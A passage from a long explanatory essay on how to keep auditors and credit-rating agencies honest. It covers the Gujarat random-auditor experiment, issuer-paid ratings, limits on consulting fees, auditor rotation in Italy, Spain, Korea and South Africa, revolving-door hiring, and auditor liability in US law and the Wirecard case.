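The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system made the effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between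 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Honest reports led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

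More government inspections did not have the same effect. In a preliminary analysis for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the project, Duflo and colleagues looked at plants where official inspections had doubled from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### Which part of the reform did the work?

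The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them one at a time, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have failed alone. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still make them up. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even with some back-checks. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

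Two clues suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in addition to the change in who hired the auditor. Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a back-check of one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

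In terms of the earlier incentive model, the reform both reduced what auditors stood to lose by reporting honestly and raised their chance of being caught if they didn't. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% reduction.

In 2012, according to 3ie (2019), Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts. It introduced the changes in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say in who audits whom. Plants again pay for their audits, but they can't choose the auditor, and J-PAL reports that the price is fixed.

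India's national government has since adopted random assignment too, in rules described in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency that would run the scheme.

The result is harder to transfer to financial audits, which cost more to repeat than pollution audits and depend more on judgment. A second team can measure a chimney again within days for a modest fee. The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant, against benefits that Duflo and colleagues tentatively put at $7,300. Repeating the audit of a multinational company would cost millions. Some parts are easy to repeat, and a back-check of Wirecard's bank balance would have needed little more than a letter to the bank. But two honest accountants could disagree about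 Enron's hedges, and a back-check would not show which was right.

A company's auditor also needs time to learn the business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning such auditors for longer than a year. The Gujarat auditors were mostly inventing numbers, so their response to new incentives is weaker evidence of how auditors who sincerely believe a client's accounts would respond. The experiment was also short, and over a longer period auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude.

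### When S&P began to charge issuers

Credit ratings offer a test within finance of whether it matters who pays, because the large agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and the two agencies often rated the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before July 1974, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After that, S&P's ratings rose until they matched Moody's. A general improvement in the economy can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

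S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which is the pattern a conflict of interest would produce.

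But higher ratings may be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argued that an agency gets more private information from an issuer it has a contract with. He found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. Compared with investor-paid agencies, these agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it had less information about issuers.

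Both findings can be true, since an agency could learn more from issuers and also favour those that pay the most. The shift that Jiang and colleagues measured was small compared with the failure of the mortgage ratings. S&P had charged issuers for 30 years before the mortgage securities market boomed, which suggests that issuer payment did the most damage when the securities were complex and a few banks repeatedly brought deals.

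Comparisons with Egan-Jones, a modern investor-paid agency, are also mixed. Badoer, Demiroglu and James concluded in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that where S&P rated companies higher than Egan-Jones did, inflation was part of the reason. James had been a paid expert for S&P in lawsuits, so the finding did not favour a former client. But Qin and Zhou found in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. All three large agencies charge issuers, so who pays an agency does not by itself determine how good its ratings are.

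Having both issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies may be more useful than replacing one with the other. A research summary from CFA Institute (2014) reports that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in a company's credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering that company. The growth of Fitch, which is issuer-paid like S&P, had coincided with worse ratings. When issuers can hire a rival agency, the incumbent has a reason to please them. An investor-paid rival instead gives investors a second opinion against which to judge the incumbent's ratings, somewhat like a back-check that nobody has to organise.

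### Does consulting make auditors lenient?

Congress and regulators focused more on the fees auditors earned for non-audit services. These came on top of the audit fee, so they made a client more valuable to keep. The SEC made companies disclose both kinds of fee from 2001, and researchers soon compared the fees with signs of poor auditing.

The best-known evidence against letting auditors sell consulting to the companies they audit is *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson. Companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit services were more likely to report small earnings surprises, meaning profits close to analysts' forecasts. Repeatedly landing that close is suspicious, because managers who can adjust their profits often adjust them just enough to reach the forecast. These companies also had larger discretionary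 accruals, the non-cash parts of profit that a company's sales and assets don't explain. Companies that paid higher fees for the audit itself had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to report small surprises.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied auditors' decisions rather than clients' reported numbers. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, they should have issued fewer going-concern warnings to struggling clients that paid high fees. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or the total. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they valued the fees.

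The third study, *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004), compared the fees paid to auditors by companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with those paid by similar companies that did not. By the time it was published, Congress had banned auditors from designing clients' financial computer systems and from running their internal audits. The study found no significant evidence that companies buying either service restated more often. Companies that paid more for tax advice, which Congress still allowed, restated less often. Only a category of unspecified services was associated with more restatements.

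None of these studies could assign fees at random. A company that is growing fast or buying competitors needs more advice and also tends to have unusual accruals, even if its auditor is strict. This weakens the case made by Frankel and colleagues, which relies on discretionary accruals, already a rough measure. Going-concern warnings reflect the auditor's own choice more directly, but they apply only to companies in trouble. Restatements miss any misstatements that nobody discovers.

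Later work has not settled the matter. In *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, Biswas, Griffin and Lont used a method meant to reduce measurement error and found that higher non-audit fees were associated with fewer going-concern warnings and more restatements in the years around 2002. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors gave fewer warnings as non-audit fees rose, but that fewer of their judgments turned out to be wrong. This may be because auditors who also advise a company can better judge whether it will survive.

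On average, consulting therefore seems to have little or no effect on audits. Investors may still have worried about it. Frankel and colleagues found that companies with higher non-audit fees tended to lose share value on the day the fees became public. Even if the fees had no effect on auditors' judgments, a ban could be justified to protect the appearance of independence, although disclosure might serve the same purpose. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue that the ban was unnecessary once companies had to publish the fees.

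### The rules that followed Enron

Without waiting for the research, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal services and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors may still sell tax advice and some other work if the company's audit committee approves it first. They may also tell a client how the accounting rules would treat a deal it is planning, which resembles some of the work Enron bought from Andersen.

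The act also made the audit committee, which must consist of independent directors, responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work. The finance chief whose figures are being checked can therefore no longer threaten to fire the auditor. A client independent of management can get an unwelcome answer, as Wirecard's supervisory board did when it hired KPMG to test the allegations.

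But directors see the auditor only a few times a year, and they depend on managers and the auditor for most of what they know. Enron had an audit committee, and Andersen told it much less than Andersen's staff were telling one another. Directors also don't always want bad news, because many own shares and all would have to explain why they had missed the problem.

Since June 2016, European Union rules have banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies, banks and insurers they audit. The rules also cap fees for most of the services still allowed at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If a company paid €10 million a year for its audits, the auditor could sell it up to €7 million of this other work in the following year. Enron, which paid Andersen more for other work than for its audit in 2000, would have been far over this cap.

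Compliance with this kind of cap is easy to check, but the cap limits useful and harmful services alike. The limit also rises with the audit fee, so an auditor's most important clients can still buy the most consulting. Neither a cap nor a ban removes the audit fee, which is enough to make an auditor want to keep a large client.

### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea went further than the US or the EU. After a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, it passed a law that lets listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, then requires them to accept one designated by the financial regulator for three. The company still pays the designated auditor. The first auditors designated under this system examined accounts for 2020.

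Designation changes the incentives even during the six years when the company chooses its own auditor. The chosen auditor knows that another auditor, with no past opinions to defend, will eventually take over the accounts and may find problems it let through. The company can replace an inconvenient auditor before then, but it can't avoid the designated one.

Korean regulators have for decades designated auditors for companies they considered risky. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found smaller discretionary accruals at these companies than at companies that chose their own auditors. This fits the idea that auditors are stricter when an outsider appoints them. But managers who know the regulator has singled out their company may behave better whoever audits them. A designated auditor is also usually new to the company, so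 the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who appoints the auditor from the effect of changing auditors.

The main complaint about designation is its cost. A company that can't choose another auditor has little bargaining power, and Korean companies have protested about sharp fee increases. Some of the increase may pay for work that earlier auditors skipped. In Gujarat, for example, an honest audit cost much more than the market price. But a designated auditor could also charge more for the same work, and it's impossible to tell which has happened from the fee alone. The Gujarat reform avoided this problem by fixing the price, although a fixed price is harder to set when clients differ as much as a shipyard and a bank.

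A regulator that assigns auditors may not match companies with audit firms that know their industry. Korea's regulator pairs them largely by size, so a shipbuilder could get an auditor who has never examined long shipbuilding contracts. Even if that auditor is fully independent, they may miss a problem that a specialist would see.

### The plan to assign rating agencies

The United States came close to having an outside body choose credit rating agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. It would have created a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, to choose which agency gave the first rating to each new mortgage security or similar product. The bank arranging the deal would still have had to pay for that rating, though it could also have bought others.

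This targeted rating shopping, which earlier reforms had only made less profitable. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement between the rating agencies and New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that required banks to pay upfront. An agency could then earn something from a deal even if the bank rejected its rating, but a lenient agency could still expect more future deals.

When House and Senate negotiators merged their bills, they replaced the board with a requirement that the SEC study the idea. The SEC's December 2012 report did not endorse the plan but recommended a public discussion. The SEC held that discussion the following May and never set up the board.

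Some opponents feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved and check even less themselves. Others thought that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would put in less effort. Franken's board could have rewarded accurate agencies with more assignments, but judging accuracy takes years when defaults are rare, because a careful agency and a careless one could have had much the same record until a slump.

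In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that ample evidence shows rating shopping inflates ratings. But he argues that removing the incentive to inflate would not by itself make ratings more accurate, because an agency also needs an incentive to get them right. The Gujarat results are consistent with this, because auditors there had back-checks and bonuses as well as a secure appointment.

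Whoever appoints the examiner can also be captured. A board of investors would include fund managers who benefit from generous ratings. A regulator might be reluctant to send its toughest auditor to a company that the government admires. In 2019 Germany's BaFin acted against journalists and short-sellers who doubted Wirecard, and an appointing body with that attitude could have done more harm than letting the client choose. Random assignment largely removes this danger because nobody chooses the examiner, but it makes the matching problem worse.

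### Letting an insurer hire the auditor

In 2002, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that insurers hire and pay auditors. Under his scheme, called financial statement insurance, a company would buy a policy that pays its investors for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer would therefore lose money if the auditor it hired missed false accounts.

The insurer would first examine the company and offer cover up to a maximum amount at a set premium. Shareholders would vote on how much to buy, and the company would publish the amount of cover and the premium. The auditor would then audit the company for the insurer. If it gave a clean opinion, the policy would take effect. If not, the insurer could change the terms or refuse cover. Investors would also learn something from the premium, because a company with doubtful accounts would pay more for the same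 cover or fail to get it.

Suppose a policy covers $500 million, and after an ordinary audit there is a 2% chance that the insurer has to pay all of it. The expected payout is $10 million. If another $3 million of audit work would halve that chance, it would cut the expected payout by $5 million, so the insurer should pay for it. A manager with something to hide would not want the extra work done.

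In the same example, the insurer would skip the extra work if it cost $6 million, even if investors stood to lose billions beyond what the policy covered. Losses at a company the size of Enron or Wirecard would be too large for most insurers to cover in full, so the insurer would usually want less auditing than the investors do.

Ronen's scheme remains a proposal, and several of its weaknesses would appear only in use. The company would still choose the insurer, and could shop for one that asks few questions. An insurer that must pay for its mistakes has more reason than an auditor to resist pressure from the company. But claims may arrive years after the premiums, and an insurance manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may underprice the risk. The company's managers and investors might also become less careful once they were covered. After a collapse, the two sides would have to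 argue over how much of the fall in the share price came from false accounts rather than a failing business, and the insurer would have a financial reason to defend the accounts it had paid to check.

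## Does it help to limit how long auditor and client stay together?

South Korea's system of designated auditors forces a company to change its audit firm every few years. Other countries require a change but let the company choose the new auditor. In either case, an auditor that must soon leave has less future income to lose by upsetting the client.

Regulators limit relationships between auditors and clients in three ways. Partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit, but the audit firm keeps the client. Firm rotation makes the company hire a different audit firm. A cooling-off period makes auditors wait before they take certain jobs at a company they have audited.

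The United States requires partner rotation and a cooling-off period. Under SEC staff guidance from PwC (2003), the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Other partners on the audit must leave after seven years and stay away for two. Members of the audit team must wait one year before taking a job overseeing the client's financial reporting. If one of them takes such a job sooner, the whole audit firm loses its independence, according to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*. No US rule limits how long the firm itself can stay.

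Since June 2016, the European Union has limited audit firms to ten years with the same listed company, bank or insurer, and member states may set a shorter limit (article reproduced in Better Regulation's *Duration of the audit engagement*). Member states may also allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly (Chartered Accountants Ireland, *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*). The trade body Accountancy Europe (2022) found that 18 European countries allowed an extension after a tender, 15 of them by ten years. The existing auditor can win that tender, so in much of Europe a company can keep the same auditor for 20 years.

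### What a deadline changes

In the earlier incentive model, an auditor with a 5% chance of being caught gained by hiding a serious problem if it had more than $30 million in future profit to protect. Suppose the client brings the auditor $5 million in profit a year.

Under a ten-year limit, the firm can expect to earn another $45 million in profit after its first year, $30 million after its fourth and nothing after its tenth. It therefore makes more money by staying silent in the first three years, does equally well either way in the fourth, and makes more by being honest from the fifth. Under a 20-year limit, it makes more by staying silent for the first 13 years.

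An audit firm also has more reason to be honest if it expects a rival to take over and read its files. If this raises the chance of exposure to 10%, the threshold doubles to $60 million and honesty is more profitable throughout a ten-year term. Partner rotation provides less of this benefit, because a new partner who reports an old mistake embarrasses a colleague and their own firm.

This example assumes that the auditor has found the problem. That is harder in the first years with a client, when the auditor knows the business least and has to rely more on the managers' explanations. Pettinicchio (2020) points out in *Empirical evidence* that rotation may also discourage auditors from learning much about a client they will have to give up.

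A large company may also struggle to find a replacement. The four largest firms audited about 96% of Australia's 200 largest listed companies in 2022, according to an Australian Treasury paper on possible reforms (2026). A company that already buys consulting from the other three may find that none of them is independent enough to take over the audit.

### What happened in Italy

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, according to *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (2012). In the most studied system, a company appoints its auditor for three years and can renew twice, for a maximum of nine years.

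*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues) examined fees, working hours and the quality of audited earnings when Italian companies changed auditors. In the first year, new auditors charged 16% less than normal but worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Above-normal fees in later years more than made up for the discount. Earnings quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

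The discount on a new auditor's opening fee suggests that rotation does not remove the auditor's financial interest in keeping a client, since each new firm has to earn the discount back.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared the three-year terms with one another in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*. They expected auditors to be more lenient in the first two terms, when they still hoped to be reappointed, than in the third, when they had to leave regardless of what they reported. They measured quality by discretionary, or unexplained, accruals. Bocconi University, where two of the three worked, reported that quality was best in the third term.

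Both studies found better results later in the relationship, but they point to opposite policies. If auditors improve because they learn about the client, forcing them out wastes that knowledge. If they improve because they no longer need to win reappointment, the deadline is working. Comparing years four to six with years seven to nine would help to separate these explanations. An auditor has probably learned most of what it needs by the fourth year, so an improvement in the final term would be more likely to come from the deadline.

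### Why accruals are weak evidence

Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million, but its operations brought in only $70 million in cash. The other $30 million is accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. If a statistical model predicts $20 million of accruals for a company with similar sales and assets, $10 million remains unexplained. The managers may have inflated the profit, or the company may have delivered a large order in December that the customer has not yet paid for. Researchers who treat the $10 million as a sign of a lenient auditor can't tell which explanation is right.

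The measure can also miss serious deception. Wirecard recorded its supposed profits as cash in a trustee's accounts, so profit and cash rose together and the false profits would have added little to its accruals. Enron's disguised loans increased its reported operating cash, which would have made its accruals look smaller.

When a new auditor makes the client correct an old error, the correction may cause a large, unusual accrual in that year's accounts. A study that counts all large unexplained accruals as bad would rate this as a worse audit, even though catching old errors is one of the main reasons for changing auditors. The Italian results are therefore better evidence about the cost of rotation than about whether auditors became more truthful.

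### Spain and the EU rule

*Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* (Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar et al., 2007) found, from parliamentary hearings, newspapers and other documents, that Spain never enforced its rotation rule. Opponents of firm rotation have nevertheless often cited Spain as a country that tried it and gave up. Legislators removed the rule without evident reference to how Spanish audits had gone, and Spanish parties and regulators were discussing whether to bring it back while other countries were citing its removal.

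The mistake persists in the Australian Treasury's paper, which repeats a list of countries said to have reversed firm rotation that includes Spain. South Korea is also on the list, despite its designation system.

A later Spanish study, *El efecto de la rotación de socio en la calidad*, used a measure closer to the auditor's own decision. It examined whether large companies in financial distress were more likely to receive a going-concern warning if they had changed their audit partner or firm. According to *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, the study concluded that compulsory firm rotation would probably be expensive without necessarily improving audits. But the companies, observed between 1998 and 2010, were not subject to a rotation rule. A struggling company that chooses to change auditors may be trying to escape a strict one, so the results are weak evidence about what happens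 when the law requires every company to change.

The EU rule should eventually provide better evidence, because it covers thousands of companies and countries apply different limits. But it took effect together with the restrictions on consulting, and existing engagements had long transition periods, so simply comparing audits before and after 2016 would not isolate the effect of rotation. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* examines how the rule affected audit and non-audit fees in Spain, which helps in judging the rule's cost but not whether auditors report more problems.

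There is even less evidence on partner rotation. Richard Hatfield, a professor at the University of Alabama, and two other academics compared it with firm rotation. He told Treasury & Risk (*A New Spin for Audit*, 2011) that auditors and clients did grow more familiar over time, but that changing the firm brought no significant benefit over changing the individual auditors. If a country is going to require rotation at all, that is an argument for choosing the cheaper rule.

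Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, reviewed the research on firm rotation and found that nobody had shown that its benefits exceeded its costs. The review appeared in a journal published by an institute run by EY, which stands to lose clients under mandatory rotation, but its conclusion matches the evidence from Italy and Spain.

### Why the United States and South Africa have no firm rotation

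In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on whether American companies should have to change audit firms. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, its chairman, Doty (2011), described the fact that clients pay their auditors as a "fundamental conflict" and suggested rotation as a way to offset it.

WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* reports that companies, their audit committees and accounting firms objected strongly to mandatory rotation. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to stop the PCAOB from requiring it (LegiScan, *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act*, 2013). Robert Hurt, the Republican who introduced the bill, told the House that rotation would seriously harm businesses, investors and consumers (Congressional Record, 2013).

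The bill still needed approval from the Senate and the president (Journal of Accountancy, 2013), and it never became law. The Australian Treasury's paper is therefore wrong that the United States has prohibited firm rotation. Instead, the PCAOB stopped pursuing mandatory rotation, as Doty told the SEC in February 2014.

In 2017, South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors, issued a rule limiting audit firms to ten years with the same listed company or other public interest entity. The rule took effect on 1 April 2023. Two months later, the Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside in *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023), a challenge brought by a group of accountants. The court ruled that the regulator lacked the power to impose rotation, according to Webber Wentzel's *Supreme Court of Appeal strikes out the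 mandatory audit firm rotation rule*.

CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!* reported that 91% of the country's listed companies had already changed audit firms by then. The regulator said it would continue to encourage regular changes. Neither the court's decision nor the PCAOB's retreat was based on a finding that rotation makes audits worse.

Australia has since begun to review the question again. Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, traces the review to a 2023 scandal in which PwC used confidential government tax plans to win clients. The Treasury's options include a public tender for the audit every ten years and a change of audit firm every 20, though companies might be allowed to keep their firm if they explain why. In 2022, Australia's 200 largest listed companies had kept their audit firms for an average of 13.2 years, and one had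 kept its firm for 58. The Treasury closed its consultation on 12 August 2026.

The US SEC is reviewing its guidance on auditor independence. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in May 2026 that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its own older ethics rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). In June he denied that the SEC wanted to weaken independence. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that directors of one company had complained to Hohl that the existing restrictions left them with no choice of auditor. Firm rotation would make that problem worse.

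### Staff who go to work for the client

Many Andersen accountants took jobs at Enron, but that doesn't show whether any of them had been lenient in the hope of being hired. Credit ratings offer a better test, because several agencies often rate the same company and their ratings can be compared.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. If a company's finances improved, all the agencies should have raised their ratings, so a rise at the analyst's agency alone suggested inflation. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. The study found no evidence that they did this for other companies they rated, so they were unlikely to have just been generous raters.

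But the prospect of a job can also encourage good work, because if banks want skilled analysts, an analyst can attract an offer by being accurate. By contrast, Barney Frank, after whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, thought it went against human nature to criticise a company and then hope it would hire you, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019).

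Kempf studied Moody's analysts who rated mortgage securities and similar products. Those who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities from their future employers, where they did no better. ProMarket reports that their accuracy on those securities got worse during their last year at Moody's. Their greater accuracy on other securities may reflect talent rather than ambition, since banks probably tried to hire the best analysts. Even so, a permanent ban on such moves could make it harder for agencies to recruit good people, and the bias it would target seems to be concentrated in ratings of the future employer's securities shortly before the move.

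Cooling-off periods target that bias more narrowly. If an auditor has to wait a year before joining a client, the client can't reward a favourable opinion with an immediate job. The wait also gives the audit team time to change checks that their former colleague knows how to avoid. But an auditor can still hope for a job later, and the US rule doesn't cover jobs outside financial reporting. When an analyst at a rating agency joins a company they helped to rate, the Dodd-Frank Act requires the agency to disclose the move and review the earlier ratings. These steps can uncover favours that a waiting period failed to deter.

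Of the three rules, a short cooling-off period has the best support, especially when combined with a review of the departing employee's recent work. The evidence comes from ratings rather than audits, but it shows that analysts were biased towards the companies that later hired them, and the rule imposes little burden. Partner rotation is reasonable because it brings in a new person while the firm keeps its knowledge of the client, though it probably won't expose mistakes that the firm wants to hide. The case for compulsory firm rotation as a general rule is weak. Its main benefit is that an outsider examines old decisions, and a regulator could get some of that benefit from back-checks without replacing the auditor.

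## Do lawsuits, fines and inspections keep auditors honest?

Rotation and outside appointment lower what an auditor gains by pleasing a client. Lawsuits, fines and lost business raise the cost of a false report (L in the earlier incentive model), and inspections raise the chance that somebody finds it (d). Both are hard to raise far enough. Courts have often shielded auditors and rating agencies from claims by people who lost money, and regulators hesitate to impose a penalty that would close one of the few remaining large audit firms.

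### Who can sue an auditor, and for what

The company that hires an auditor can sue it for negligence, which means failing to take the care a competent auditor would have. Suing is harder for outsiders because they have no contract with the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue for ordinary negligence, because one oversight could then make an accountant liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, and a jury could treat gross negligence as evidence of it. Many states have since let a somewhat wider group sue for negligence, typically people the auditor knew would rely on the report.

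Under US federal law, when investors can sue an auditor depends on how they bought their shares. Those who bought in a public offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the audited accounts in the offering document contained a material misstatement. They don't have to prove intent, and the auditor avoids liability only by showing that it investigated reasonably. Most investors buy shares from other investors on an exchange and have to sue under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In a 1976 case against the audit firm Ernst & Ernst, the Supreme Court held that these suits require proof of an intent to deceive. Lower courts also accept extreme recklessness, but not carelessness.

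Two changes in the 1990s made these suits harder to win. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private investors cannot sue someone who merely helped another party commit securities fraud. Investors could still sue an auditor over a false audit opinion, because the opinion is the auditor's own statement. But they could no longer sue an accounting firm just for helping a client design a deceptive deal, which is part of what Enron later paid Andersen to do. In 1995, Congress restored the power to pursue helpers to the SEC, but not to investors.

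The law that did this, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, passed over President Clinton's veto. Its supporters wanted to stop lawyers who sued whenever a share price fell and hoped the company and its auditor would settle. Investors must now present facts that create a "strong inference" that the auditor acted with the required state of mind. They generally have to do this before the court will order the auditor to hand over its files, where the best evidence usually is.

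The act also limited how much an auditor pays when it loses a lawsuit. Suppose investors lose $1 billion, the company is bankrupt, and a jury assigns 20% of the responsibility to the auditor. Under the old rule, the auditor could have owed the full $1 billion. Under the new rule, it owes $200 million, plus at most another $100 million towards the share that the bankrupt company can't pay. It owes somewhat more if small investors lost a large part of their savings. An auditor that knowingly took part in the fraud still owes the full $1 billion.

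*Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) found that, after the act took effect, auditors were less likely to have given a going-concern warning to companies that then went bankrupt. This is consistent with weaker liability making auditors more lenient. But the act covered all auditors of listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Struggling companies may also have looked healthier during the boom of the late 1990s.

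### When damages are too small or too large

A low cap on damages limits what a firm pays for a false report, as the earlier example of a $4 million cap showed, so the firm could treat damages as a cost of doing business. Insurance weakens the deterrent further because the insurer pays the damages and the firm pays mainly through its premiums.

Increasing damages beyond what a firm can pay doesn't make the threat stronger. A firm with $2 billion in assets has no more reason to fear a claim for $10 billion than one for $3 billion. The authorities may also be unwilling to carry out a threat that would destroy the firm. Since Andersen's indictment and collapse, four firms have audited nearly all of the largest American companies. If one more closed, some companies would struggle to find another auditor.

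The Justice Department faced this choice in 2005, when KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters to wealthy clients. Prosecutors charged several individuals but agreed not to prosecute the firm if it paid $456 million and met certain conditions. Andersen's collapse had given them good reason to hesitate. But each of the four firms can now expect similar treatment, so the most severe penalty in the law deters them much less.

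The threat of a penalty is more credible when the penalty would hurt an audit firm without closing it. The German regulator APAS, for example, barred EY from taking new listed clients for two years. Fining individuals or banning them from the profession also targets incentives more precisely, because a partner such as David Duncan at Andersen may gain from keeping a client even when the firm would not.

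### Wirecard and the €4 million cap

When EY audited Wirecard, German law capped an auditor's liability at €4 million per audit of a listed company, even for gross negligence (Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany*, 2021). The company could recover more only if the auditor had acted with intent (Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal*). This rule gives a claim only to the audited company (Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity*), so shareholders have to rely on general tort law, which usually requires proof that the auditor at least knowingly accepted the risk of harming them.

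About 50,000 shareholders registered claims totalling about €8.5 billion against Wirecard's insolvent estate, which holds about €650 million, according to *BGH* (Fiedler, 2025). EY approved the accounts for 2014 to 2018, so five capped claims would have come to €20 million, or about 0.2% of the amount shareholders claimed. This money would have gone to the estate, not directly to shareholders. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that shareholders' claims for damages are not ordinary insolvency claims, according to SZA (2025), the law firm that represented the administrator. Shareholders must therefore wait behind lenders and suppliers, and they are unlikely to get anything from Wirecard itself.

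That left EY as the only solvent target. Thousands of investors sued it, and a Munich court referred their common questions to a model case, a procedure in which judges settle a shared question once for all claimants. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court removed the claims against EY from the model case (BayObLG, *Verfahren nach dem Kapitalanleger-Musterverfahrensgesetz wegen möglicher Verletzung von fehlerhaften Kapitalmarktinformationen*, 2025). The law then in force allowed model cases about false public information, and the judges held that EY's audit opinions did not count as EY's own public information because EY had given them to Wirecard, which then published them.

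The reasoning seems to conflict with the purpose of an audit, since the opinion exists to benefit outsiders. But the judges ruled only on which claims fitted a particular procedure and did not assess whether EY's audits were adequate. Parliament had already changed that procedure, and the version of the law that took effect in July 2024 expressly covers audit opinions. However, Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025) warned that the change might come too late for Wirecard's investors.

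The Federal Court of Justice rejected the appeals of the lead claimant, a bank employee from Hesse who had lost half a million euros, and 1,076 other investors, as Knauth (2026) reported in *Wirecard-Skandal* that October. Investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as an auditor. Some of their lawyers welcomed the decision, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), because they can now ask the courts to resume suits that had been on hold for years. The same court had already ruled for a bank that had lent to Wirecard and sued EY, finding that the lower courts should not have suspended the bank's suit to await the model case (Glade Michel Wirtz, 2026).

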